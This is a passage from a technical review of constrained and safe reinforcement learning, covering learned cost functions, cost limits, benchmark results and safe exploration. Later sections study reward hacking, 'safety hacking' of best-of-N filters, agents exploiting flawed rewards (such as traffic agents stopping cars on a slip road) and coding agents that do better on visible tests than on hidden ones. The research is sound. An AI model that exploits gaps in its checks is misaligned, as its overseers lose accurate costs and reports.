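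Mistakes in the learned cost can also affect which labels the algorithm gets next. If the algorithm wrongly treats the gate as unsafe, the robot stays away and the evaluator never sees a safe run that would correct the mistake. The evaluator does correct the opposite mistake, such as wrongly treating the courtyard as safe, because the robot goes there. Chirra and colleagues think this feedback loop helps explain why their agents became too cautious when the algorithm kept only recent labels.

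Someone also has to choose the cost limit. Chirra and colleagues give it to the algorithm. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, try to learn it along with the cost, using only a safe or unsafe label for each run. The cost and the limit are hard to separate, because adding 10 to both the limit and every run's total cost leaves every label the same. When Low and Kumar learned them as separate quantities, the agent's true cost in one task averaged 284, against a limit of 25.

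Their better method estimates how much each step reduces the probability that the run still counts as safe. It kept the average true cost below 25 in all twelve test tasks. In eight of these, it used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs during training, after pre-training on other labelled data. But the designer still had to choose what share of runs should be safe, which Low and Kumar set at 90%. The labels also depended on the limit of 25, because the script marked a run as unsafe when its true cost exceeded that number. A human evaluator would have to decide how many collisions are too many, and two evaluators might disagree. In learning from demonstrations, the limit is the expert's own level of cost, so the designer sets it by choosing a careful or careless expert.

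### Are prohibitions easier to learn than goals?

Ray and colleagues also conjectured that safety requirements are easier to learn when designers separate them from the task. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a reason to expect this. It argues that an algorithm can learn safety implicitly, through a reward that penalises unsafe behaviour, but that modelling safety explicitly is essential if the learned reward is to transfer efficiently to new tasks. For example, a single reward fitted to a courier's trips would mix the wish to reach one address with the wish to avoid the playground, and only the second is useful for the next delivery. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) tries to split a learned reward into a part for the task and constraints that apply to any task.

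Learning a cost function isn't automatically easier than learning a reward function, because the two have the same mathematical form. Chirra, Li, Low, Chua and their colleagues all supply the correct reward in their experiments, which removes half of the problem. Chirra and colleagues also assume that every step is either safe or unsafe, which leaves fewer possibilities to choose between and could make learning easier whether the signal is called a cost or a reward. Until recently, there was little relevant theory either. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that existing methods for inferring constraints had no analysis of how much data they need, although researchers had begun to prove such results for rewards.

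A direct test would train one agent on a single combined reward and another on a separate reward and cost, using the same number of human judgements about the same task, and then compare which agent did the task with less true harm. None of these experiments does this. In the robot experiments, the script also generates its labels from an already written cost function, so the results show that an algorithm can recover a known cost, but not that it can learn one that nobody knows how to write. Learning a prohibition from feedback is therefore feasible in simulation, but it is only an assumption that this is easier than learning a reward.

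The conjecture about transfer would be easy to test in the same simulators. The robot has to avoid vases in the Goal task and pillars in the Push task. Researchers could learn a cost function in Goal, use it in Push without new labels, and see whether the agent avoids the pillars.

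## How reliably do trained agents keep to the constraints they are given?

An agent trained with a perfect cost function may still exceed its cost limit, or stay within it on average but occasionally do something terrible. It may also do most of its damage during training.

### What the limit applies to

Let X be the total cost of one episode, so that C(π) is the average of X. Ray and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues describe several kinds of limit, including these:

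| The limit applies to | Formula |
|---|---|
| the average | E[X] ≤ d |
| the probability of a bad episode | P(X > d) ≤ p |
| the worst fraction α of episodes | E[X, over those episodes only] ≤ d |
| every state | E[c(s, a)] ≤ d for every state s |
| every episode, almost surely | P(X ≤ d) = 1 |

"Almost surely" means with probability one. The average over the worst fraction has a name, conditional value at risk or CVaR.

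Two robots can have the same average cost even if their unsafe steps are distributed very differently. In this example, each episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step has a cost of 1. One robot takes 20 unsafe steps in every episode. The other takes none in 98 episodes out of 100, but spends all 1,000 steps of the other two in a danger area. Both have an average cost of 20 per episode.

| Requirement | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
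|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 20, met | 20, met |
| At most a 1% chance of a cost above 25 | 0%, met | 2%, broken |
| Average over the worst 1% of episodes at most 25 | 20, met | 1,000, broken |
| Cost never above 25 | met | broken |
| No unsafe step, ever | broken | broken |

A limit at every state stops an agent from exceeding the limit in one state and making up for it by staying below the limit in another. Under an average limit, the delivery robot could cross the courtyard more often if some of its jobs went elsewhere. A limit at the point where the two routes split would prevent this.

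The stricter limits are harder to train for. Wachi and colleagues note that most work on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation instead limits the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never less than this probability. An average of at most 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees at most a 1% chance of having any. But this limit can be far stricter than necessary. The erratic robot has only a 2% chance of an unsafe episode, but it averages 20 unsafe steps per episode. To guarantee a 2% chance this way, its average would have to be at most 0.02, a thousandth of what it is.

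### Scratches and disasters

None of these limits can distinguish between harms that have the same cost. If the cost is 1 for any time step with harm and 0 otherwise, a robot that scratches a flowerpot for 20 time steps has the same total cost as one that knocks over 20 people, one per time step.

The designer could make the cost 1 for a scratch and 1,000 for an injury. But if the limit on the average cost per episode were 25, the robot could injure someone in one episode out of 40, provided it scratched nothing. Separate limits for scratches and injuries would prevent it from offsetting injuries by avoiding scratches. The cost can also measure severity directly when a physical quantity tracks the harm. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model race car whose cost was the kinetic energy it lost in collisions, so a hard crash had a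 higher cost than a light touch.

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that average cost does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. They propose also measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. The erratic robot's worst episodes would score 1 on this measure, while the steady robot could never score above 0.02. But a disaster that takes a single step would score only 0.001, so the measure is better at detecting long violations than brief, severe ones.

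### Safety Gym's first results

In 2019 Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms on 18 Safety Gym environments, which combine three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. They set a limit of 25 on the average cost per 1,000-step episode and ran each algorithm in each environment with three random seeds. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, are standard in deep reinforcement learning and did not take the cost into account. The other three were CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO.

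All scores are relative to unconstrained PPO. "Violation" is the cost above the limit, so if PPO averaged 125 and the limit were 25, a violation of 0.026 would mean an average cost of 27.6. "Training cost" is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
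| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly eliminated the excess cost but achieved only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because PPO got part of its return by driving through danger areas. Nobody can say how much, because the highest return possible within the cost limit is unknown.

The results behind the average also varied widely between robots. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's return with Point, the simplest robot, but 0.054 with the four-legged Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing with Doggo. Doggo could learn to walk and reach goals when its training ignored the cost, and constrained algorithms could make progress with robots that were easy to move. But these algorithms could not teach Doggo to walk and avoid hazards at the same time, so it kept to the cost limit mostly by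 not doing the task.

Ray and colleagues warn that they tuned the algorithms by hand and that better settings might exist. They also ran only three seeds per environment, so small differences between the algorithms mean little. The gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is too large to dismiss for these reasons, and it surprised them because only CPO had a guarantee.

### How a guarantee got lost

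Achiam and colleagues start from an update that provably never breaks the limit, as long as the first policy meets it. This update penalises any change to the policy so heavily that training would take tiny steps. CPO therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed bound δ on how far the policy can move (measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The guarantee becomes weaker:

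C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε ÷ (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones.

Eckel and colleagues ran CPO with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. With these settings and ε = 1, the bound allows the next policy's cost to exceed the limit by up to 1,400. A yes/no cost with this discount factor can never add up to more than 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Even with ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140. To bring the excess down to 1 with ε = 1, the designer would have to make δ about two million times smaller, which would bring back the tiny steps.

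CPO's practical algorithm departs from the theory again by estimating costs from a limited sample of episodes. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), it also solves for each update with Taylor approximations and the inverse of a very large matrix. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to meet the limit in almost all of their environments to approximation errors. They infer that these environments were harder than the ones where CPO had succeeded before. They also left out a learned failure predictor used in the original CPO experiments.

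The Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations, but they can correct the resulting errors. If the measured cost stays too high, the multiplier keeps rising until the cost comes down, whatever caused the error. CPO calculates a new penalty from scratch at each update, so if it consistently underestimates the cost, the penalty doesn't build up to compensate. This probably explains much of the difference, though the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

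### When the limit is zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a positive limit makes sense for battery use or wear but not for catastrophes, because even one is unacceptable. If the limit is zero and costs are never negative, constraining the average cost is equivalent to requiring zero cost almost surely, since no episode can offset the cost of another. The same training methods can therefore, in principle, aim for strict safety.

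Trained agents often do badly at keeping to their constraints. Wagner and colleagues describe Lagrangian agents that are either unsafe or too cautious to finish the task, depending on the penalty. They also give a small example in which CPO gets stuck. A robot can enter a corridor or stay outside. Inside, one move earns reward and another causes an accident, so the best policy is to enter every time and always make the move that earns reward.

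A half-trained robot enters half the time and sometimes makes the wrong move. When CPO finds no nearby policy with zero cost, it switches to reducing cost as fast as it can. Entering less often reduces accidents, so CPO never raises the chance of entering above one half. Even after learning the safe move, the robot earns at most half the possible reward.

Wagner and colleagues address this by requiring each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the cost reduction possible in one step, which leaves some freedom to learn the safe move first. They prove that the ideal version reaches the lowest possible cost, and the best reward at that cost, in environments with finitely many states. Like CPO, the practical version is an approximation, and they report that it combines high safety with good task performance in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They consider only the finished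 policy and assume that training takes place in simulation, where accidents do no harm.

### Benchmark results since 2024

Eckel and colleagues built a much simpler test than Safety Gym. A dot moves around a flat surface with a forbidden region, and the best permitted spot lies in a corridor cut into that region. At the first level where the dot could enter the forbidden region, only one of five algorithms settled in that corridor within its cost limit. None did at the two harder levels, which had extra cut-outs where the dot could get trapped. One of the five algorithms limited the average over the worst half of outcomes, so a stricter kind of limit did not solve the problem.

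Results from 2025 and 2026 are better in places but show a similar trade-off. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most algorithms it tested on Bullet Safety Gymnasium, a related suite, had difficulty producing a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the limit. The paper's own method had negligible violations in all but one of these tasks but earned slightly less reward.

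*RECREG* (2026) also tests agents in Safety Gym, using agents built on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The unconstrained agent had the highest return and did little to reduce violations. A Lagrangian agent had the second-highest return but had trouble reducing violations, probably because its penalty kept fluctuating. Two agents with shields, which step in when the agent is about to do something unsafe, had fairly low violation rates and the lowest returns.

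In theory, a safety layer of this kind need not reduce performance on the task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims that an agent trained behind a safety filter can eventually do the task as well as one trained directly under hard constraints. The *RECREG* results are compatible with this, because the agents that outscored the shielded ones also broke the rules more. But Wagner and colleagues point out that such layers typically need an accurate model of the environment.

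Low benchmark costs are also weaker evidence of strict safety than they seem. As *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, Safety Gymnasium is designed around budgets for average total cost, and the usual budget is still 25. An agent that stays within that budget may still take an unsafe step in every episode.

Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. Eckel and colleagues tested each finished policy on 100 episodes. If a policy causes a disaster once in 1,000 episodes on average, there is about a 90% chance that none will occur in a test of that length. It takes about 3,000 episodes without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Even then, the result applies to deployment only if the agent meets the same conditions there as in the test.

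### Keeping to the limit while learning

When a robot learns in the real world, every policy it tries has to be safe, including the early ones. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) calls this the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. It adds that stopping just before an accident isn't enough. For example, a car that reaches a bend too fast is already in danger while still on the road.

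Most of the algorithms in the 2019 comparison can't meet this standard even in principle. They use only recent experience and have no model of the environment, so they must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them, as Ray and colleagues say. The Lagrangian agents had about a quarter of PPO's cost over all of training. Some of that cost was within their allowance, but Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a training average can hide large swings.

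Newer methods start with some knowledge of what is safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a cautious fallback policy, which they train in a simulator or from existing data. The agent also learns a model of its environment and keeps track of where that model is uncertain. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds up

cost so far + predicted cost of this action and of using the fallback from then on.

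The prediction is deliberately pessimistic and increases where the model is uncertain. If the total is below the limit, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over. For example, suppose the limit is 25 and the robot has already used 15. If the predicted cost is 8, it can try the new action, but if the prediction is 12, it can't. (The real calculation also discounts later costs.)

The agent practises risky behaviour only inside its learned model. There, an episode ends whenever the fallback would take over, and the agent gets a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid needing the fallback when it can safely earn more reward without it. As the agent collects more data, its model becomes less uncertain and the fallback takes over less often.

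In five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the fallback had trained on, SOOPER stayed within its limit throughout. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive around tyres to a goal. Over five training runs, the car ended up with about twice the fallback's reward and met the constraint throughout.

Vignola and colleagues' method draws many possible models of the environment and looks for a policy that stays below a slightly tightened limit in all of them. It has no fallback that takes over mid-run. If at least one of the models is close to the real environment, the policy is safe there too. In two simulated tasks, agents that checked the limit only against the average model broke it, while agents that checked every sampled model did not. The same comparison on the race car, with three seeds, gave a similar result.

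The guarantee can require an enormous number of models. Suppose a sampled model has a 50% chance of being accurate about any one quantity, such as speed, independently of the others. To be 95% sure that at least one model is accurate about every quantity, the algorithm needs 5 models for one quantity, about 3,100 for ten and over 3 trillion for forty. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice. They also used neural networks for the car, but the proof assumes Gaussian processes (a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction). The theorem therefore doesn't cover the car, though the car's good record is still evidence for the approach.

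Both methods limit expected cost. They require each policy the agent tries to keep its average cost within the limit with high probability, but an individual run can still go far over it. Both papers list limits on particular states as future work.

### What the guarantees assume

Other recent theorems are weaker or apply to smaller problems. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers environments with finitely many states and allows violations during an initial phase, after which every policy is safe with high probability. Doubling the episode length multiplies the main term in the bound on that phase's length by 16.

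*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves safety throughout training with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of training rounds and δ is a failure probability that the designer chooses. If δ is 0.00001, this lower bound is 99% for 1,000 rounds but zero for 100,000 rounds, so the longer run has no guarantee. Keeping the same guarantee over a longer run requires a smaller δ from the start, and therefore more data in each round.

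All such results depend on prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues say that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without it, because no policy can be certified as safe. Their theorem and the one by Wendl and colleagues share four kinds of assumption. These assumptions suit a race car much better than an open-ended agent, such as an assistant that accepts any task and works on live websites and other people's files.

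1. **A learnable model.** Both proofs need a known bound on how complicated the environment's behaviour can be. Physics and a simulator make such a bound plausible for a car. Nobody has a comparable simulator of how thousands of people will react to an assistant's messages.

2. **Accurate costs.** The theorems take the cost function as correct, which is a problem of its own. Wendl and colleagues also assume that similar actions in similar situations have similar costs. Turning the wheel slightly further usually changes little, but one wrong character in a command can delete a different folder.

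3. **A safe starting policy.** Vignola and colleagues need a policy that stays below the limit by some margin in every model they consider possible at the start. Wendl and colleagues' fallback must be at least as safe as the best permitted policy from every state, so it has to be able to take over anywhere. An assistant can often decline a task safely before it begins. Halfway through moving a company's records to a new system, stopping may be the most harmful option.

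4. **A fixed environment.** The proofs rely on uncertainty shrinking as data accumulates, which works only if old data still describes the world. Both also assume that the agent starts each episode afresh. For the car, someone can put it back at the starting line. An open-ended agent works in a world that other people keep changing and that its own actions change as well, and nobody can reset the world after it sends an email.

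A designer can make some of these assumptions more realistic by restricting the agent, for instance by having it work on copies of files that people can restore. Such restrictions limit what the agent can do, but they also make its situation more like the race car's.

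## Do constraints still hold when the agent is a more capable optimiser?

The theorems about safe exploration assume that the cost function is correct. Real cost functions fail to penalise some harmful behaviour, and whether an agent finds that behaviour depends partly on how well it searches. A delivery robot that has only learned to cross the courtyard or go around it will never discover an unpenalised short cut through the playground. A more capable robot tries more routes, so a cost function that was good enough for the first robot could allow dangerous behaviour by the second.

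### One missed plan in a thousand

A simple hypothetical model shows how constraints could fail when the agent is a more capable optimiser. Suppose a program checks every plan the agent comes up with and rejects the harmful ones, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each harmful plan, independently of the others. If the agent's search covers n harmful plans, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

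| Harmful plans searched | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. For a search of 10,000 harmful plans to keep only a 1% chance that at least one gets through, the check could miss only about one harmful plan in a million.

The model overestimates the risk if the misses cluster. Suppose the 10,000 plans are all variations on ten ideas, and the check catches either every version of an idea or none. The agent then has only ten chances, and the probability stays at about 1%. A harmful plan that gets through also does no damage unless the agent prefers it. Greater ability could make that less likely, because a better search also finds honest plans with higher rewards.

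The model could also be too optimistic, because training doesn't pick plans at random. When a harmful plan passes the check and earns a high reward, training makes similar plans more likely. The miss rate may rise as well. Engineers can only measure it on plans that existing agents produce, and a more capable agent may produce kinds of plan that nobody has tested the check on.

### Choosing the best answer that passes

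Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a real procedure that resembles this model. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, a learned filter discards those it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. "Safety hacking" is their term for picking an unsafe answer that passes the filter.

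In Wachi and colleagues' analysis, the result depends on how highly the reward model scores the unsafe answers that get through the filter. Suppose 1% of answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer that passes. If the N sampled answers include even one of these, the chosen answer will be unsafe. The probability of an unsafe choice is therefore at least 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is about 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500. They prove that this can happen even when the filter and the reward model are both very accurate on average. If such answers are ten times rarer, a search about ten times longer is just as likely to find one.

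The same theorem can give the opposite result. Suppose no unsafe answer that passes the filter can score above a certain level, and 1% of answers are safe, pass the filter and score above that level. The probability of choosing an unsafe answer from N answers is then at most 0.99ᴺ, which is 37% for 100 answers and below 1% for 500, so more search makes the system safer. The filter's average accuracy doesn't show which of these situations applies.

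In experiments with language models, safety hacking increased as N grew, mainly because unsafe answers that had passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe one. These experiments increased the amount of search when answering, which isn't the same as training a more capable agent.

### Reward hacking within the limit

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows formally how demanding it is to require a proxy that optimisation can never spoil. It defines a proxy as "hackable" if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders.

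In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its true reward is one point for each room it cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot always cleans the same rooms, but it is hackable if the robot can choose at random. For example, cleaning only the attic, half of the time, earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. Cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time earns a lower proxy reward of 0.4 but a higher true reward of 1.4.

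Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general in environments with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can choose any stochastic policy, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward gives every policy the same score. The same holds for any smaller set of policies that contains some policy and all sufficiently small changes to it.

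*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* concludes that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the set of policies or the optimisation, and it lists constrained reinforcement learning as one possible alternative to plain reward maximisation. But the paper's theorem still applies under an ordinary cost limit. If some policy is below the limit with room to spare, slightly altered versions of it are below the limit too, so the theorem covers the permitted policies and a flawed reward is still hackable within the limit.

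Hackability is less alarming than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, whether or not any training run would find those policies. For example, a proxy for washing dishes gives no credit for solving climate change, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find a policy that solves it. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking, and that experiments are needed to find out how often hacking happens.

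### Experiments with more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the best-known early experiments, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game, and trained networks of increasing size on each. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of these it fell suddenly.

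In one of the traffic simulations, cars had to merge onto a highway, and the flawed reward measured average speed instead of journey times, which the true reward measured. Small networks learned to merge with only a slight delay to the other cars. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that nobody on the highway had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

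Pan and colleagues didn't use cost limits, but their results suggest which failures a limit could prevent. Four of their nine rewards measured the right things with the wrong weights, for example by penalising lane changes too lightly. A cost limit would spare the designer from choosing such a weight. However, only one of these four rewards failed as the networks grew, and another failed when training ran for longer. The remaining four failures came from measuring the wrong quantity, leaving a quantity out or measuring one in too few places, and a cost function can have all of these flaws.

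Not every study finds that greater capability makes things worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained language models against a learned reward model and used a second, "gold" reward model as the true reward. Larger and smaller language models ended up with very similar gaps between the learned and gold rewards.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, but every model had a gap. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in one environment, where its measure of hacking was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion.

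How a model is trained may matter more than its size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while a related model tuned with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey draws no general conclusion about scale from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training, prompting and design.

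A designer could try to improve the check along with the agent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fits a formula that predicts the true reward from the amount of optimisation and the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In the experiments, a much larger reward model supplied these comparisons in place of people. The formula suggests that more comparisons can support more optimisation. A larger reward model is not enough by itself. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to fool the model. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones on most types of attack.

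None of these experiments trained agents of increasing capability under an explicit cost limit. The experiments on safety hacking come closest, since they increased the amount of search while keeping a learned constraint. Researchers have tried constraints as a remedy for over-optimisation in chat models, but the claim that an imperfect cost function becomes a worse guide as agents improve is still an extrapolation from work on rewards. A good test would use Pan and colleagues' simulations to train agents of several sizes under the same limit and the same cost function with a known gap, then compare their true costs.

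### Staying close to a trusted policy

If exploits look very different from normal behaviour, a designer could discourage them by penalising the agent for moving away from a policy that people already trust. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, train agents to maximise

proxy reward − λ × distance from the trusted policy.

The distance compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. (In the version with a guarantee, it is the square root of a statistical measure called the χ² divergence.) Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, and σ the standard deviation of the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give the weight as

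λ = σ√(1 − r²).

With σ equal to 1, λ is about 0.44 for a correlation r of 0.9 and 0.87 for an r of 0.5, so a worse proxy keeps the agent closer to the trusted policy. Any policy that scores higher than the trusted one on this objective must also have a higher true reward, however capable the optimiser that found it. But estimating r requires judging the true reward for at least a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour.

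Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in several environments, including some from Pan and colleagues, and report that it improved the true reward in all of them. They found the more common penalty, which compares only action probabilities, harder to tune. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had already found that a penalty of this type gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy.

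The distance is infinite if the agent does anything that the trusted policy never does. This would rule out grinding dirt into invisible dust, but also a better way of cleaning that nobody has tried. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) ask whether any weight can allow such improvements and still block the exploits.

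Suppose a trusted policy has a proxy reward of 2, and other policies are penalised by λ times their distance from it. The policy the designer wants has a proxy reward of 5 at a distance of 1, and an exploit has a proxy reward of 8 at a distance of 3. The wanted policy beats the trusted one if λ is below 3 and beats the exploit if λ is above 1.5, so a λ of 2 works. Now suppose a more capable agent finds an exploit worth 20 at the same distance. No λ works in this case, because it would have to be above 7.5 to block the exploit and below 3 to allow the improvement.

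Opryshko and colleagues checked for this in four small gridworlds. In each, they compared a safe policy, one that exploited the reward and one trained on the true reward. They had to make the policies partly random to calculate the distances, and did this in two ways. For the distance that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the table gives the share of ten training runs in which some weight ranked the policy trained on the true reward first.

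| Gridworld | Better actions more likely | Best action, with 5% random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 60% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 40% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 30% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% |

In many cases, no weight worked. But the results depend heavily on how randomness was added, and the researchers only ranked finished policies. An agent trained on the objective might have learned another policy that was both safe and better than the trusted one.

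Their own method doesn't need a trusted policy. Before the agent learns from a surprising new experience, the algorithm simulates further training with and without it. It discards the experience if the policy trained with it scores lower under the agent's current estimate of reward. In seven tasks, this did about as well as training on the true reward. In the gridworlds, though, the agents first trained in a version without the exploit, which someone can build only if they already know about the exploit. In the three simulated robot tasks, data from random behaviour was enough for this initial training.

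Keeping a system's choices close to the original mix of passing answers also can't repair a bad safety filter. Suppose 0.1% of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe. Wachi and colleagues bound how much any method of choosing among those answers can raise that share. If the χ² divergence from the original mix is at most 1, the unsafe share can't exceed about 3.3%, however many answers the system searches. That is much better than near-certain failure, but it could still be about 33 times the original rate.

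### Putting safety terms first

In these methods a large enough reward can still make up for distance. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an objective in which reward can never make up for a loss of safety. The aim is corrigibility, which means that people can correct the agent or shut it down. The objective is a weighted sum of five terms, in this order of priority:

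1. waiting for human approval before acting
2. keeping the off-switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task.

The weights differ enough that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on one of the first four terms. The method therefore imitates a strict priority by using very large fixed penalties. This is possible only because the task reward has a fixed maximum. Nayebi (2025) notes in the conference talk *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* that an unlimited task reward could outweigh any finite penalty.

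Nayebi proves that, in a one-round game with a human who can switch it off, an agent that maximises this sum always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. This holds even if the human is irrational. But the further claim that people benefit from the agent assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever its action is likely to do more harm than good.

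Real agents would have to learn the five terms and would maximise them imperfectly. For this case, Nayebi shows that the probability of a safety failure is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as an average (mean squared error), but the theorem uses the largest error in any possible situation. This matters a great deal for a capable optimiser. If the truthfulness term misses one lie in 1,000, its average error is small, but its largest error is the difference between a lie and the truth. The upper limit on the probability of failure then comes out above 100%, so it rules out nothing.

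The theorem for longer interactions needs even stronger assumptions. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed

2γ ÷ (1 − γ) × the largest possible size of the weighted sum,

where γ is the discount factor. One of these margins can't be larger than the weight on irreversible effects, while the weighted sum can be more than 4.5 times that weight. Putting these together, the condition can hold only if γ is below 0.1. Such an agent values a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one, whereas deep reinforcement learning often uses a γ of 0.99. With γ this low, the formula also multiplies the errors by more than a billion over ten rounds.

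The safety terms evaluate one step at a time, so a short horizon may not weaken them much, but it would make the agent bad at any task that needs planning. A guarantee for agents that plan ahead would need a different proof.

An agent that always waits for approval would also be slow to work with. In the talk, Nayebi plans a coding or web agent in which a trained classifier decides which actions can go ahead without approval, and actions with very uncertain effects count as unsafe. He leaves open whether developers can collect enough data to train the safety terms reliably. The classifier would also be another imperfect check that a capable agent could search for ways around. Nayebi accepts that the method moves the risk of reward hacking into the quality of the evaluation. This is the relocation objection again, but applied to a short list of safety terms instead of everything people value.

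### Costs that err on the side of caution

The cost function in a constraint can meet a weaker condition than the theorem on hackability sets for a proxy. It can rank policies in the wrong order, provided it never underestimates a policy's true cost. If the measured cost is at least as high as the true cost for every action in every state, any policy that keeps measured cost within the limit also keeps true cost within it. This holds however capable the agent is, because there are no underestimated costs for it to exploit.

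A designer could approach this ideal by assuming the worst wherever the cost is uncertain. For example, a delivery robot could treat every place with few records as unsafe. The playground would then have a cost even if no one had thought to assign it one, but so would a harmless new footpath until someone checked it. A more capable robot could make use of more unfamiliar places, so this rule would restrict it more.

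*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested imperfect safety signals in a planner that finds a path to a goal around a forbidden area. When the measured distances were noisy, or a network had learned them from only half of the space, the planner treated safe places as dangerous and stopped short of the goal. When the distances were exact but the planner's model of motion had the speed wrong by 80%, it reached the goal and broke the limits in three runs out of five. A safety signal that errs on the side of caution may therefore give little protection if the agent mispredicts where its actions will take it.

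The designer also has to know where the cost is uncertain. A common approach is to train several cost models and use the highest estimate. If five models each miss one harmful plan in 1,000 and their errors are independent, all five will miss only one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). But if they all learned from similar examples, they may miss the same plans, and five models could be little better than one. In *HARVE*, two reward models from different families both did worse than chance on the same type of attack, so the second would often have failed to correct the first.

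### The right cost and the wrong lesson

An agent can also break a constraint when its cost function is perfect. It may have learned the wrong rule, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to go right instead of getting the coin. Suppose a delivery robot that must stay out of playgrounds trains in a city where every playground has a fence. It may learn to avoid fences, which keeps its cost at zero. In a city with open playgrounds, it would drive across them. The cost function would count every crossing, but if training has ended, nothing uses that count to change the policy.

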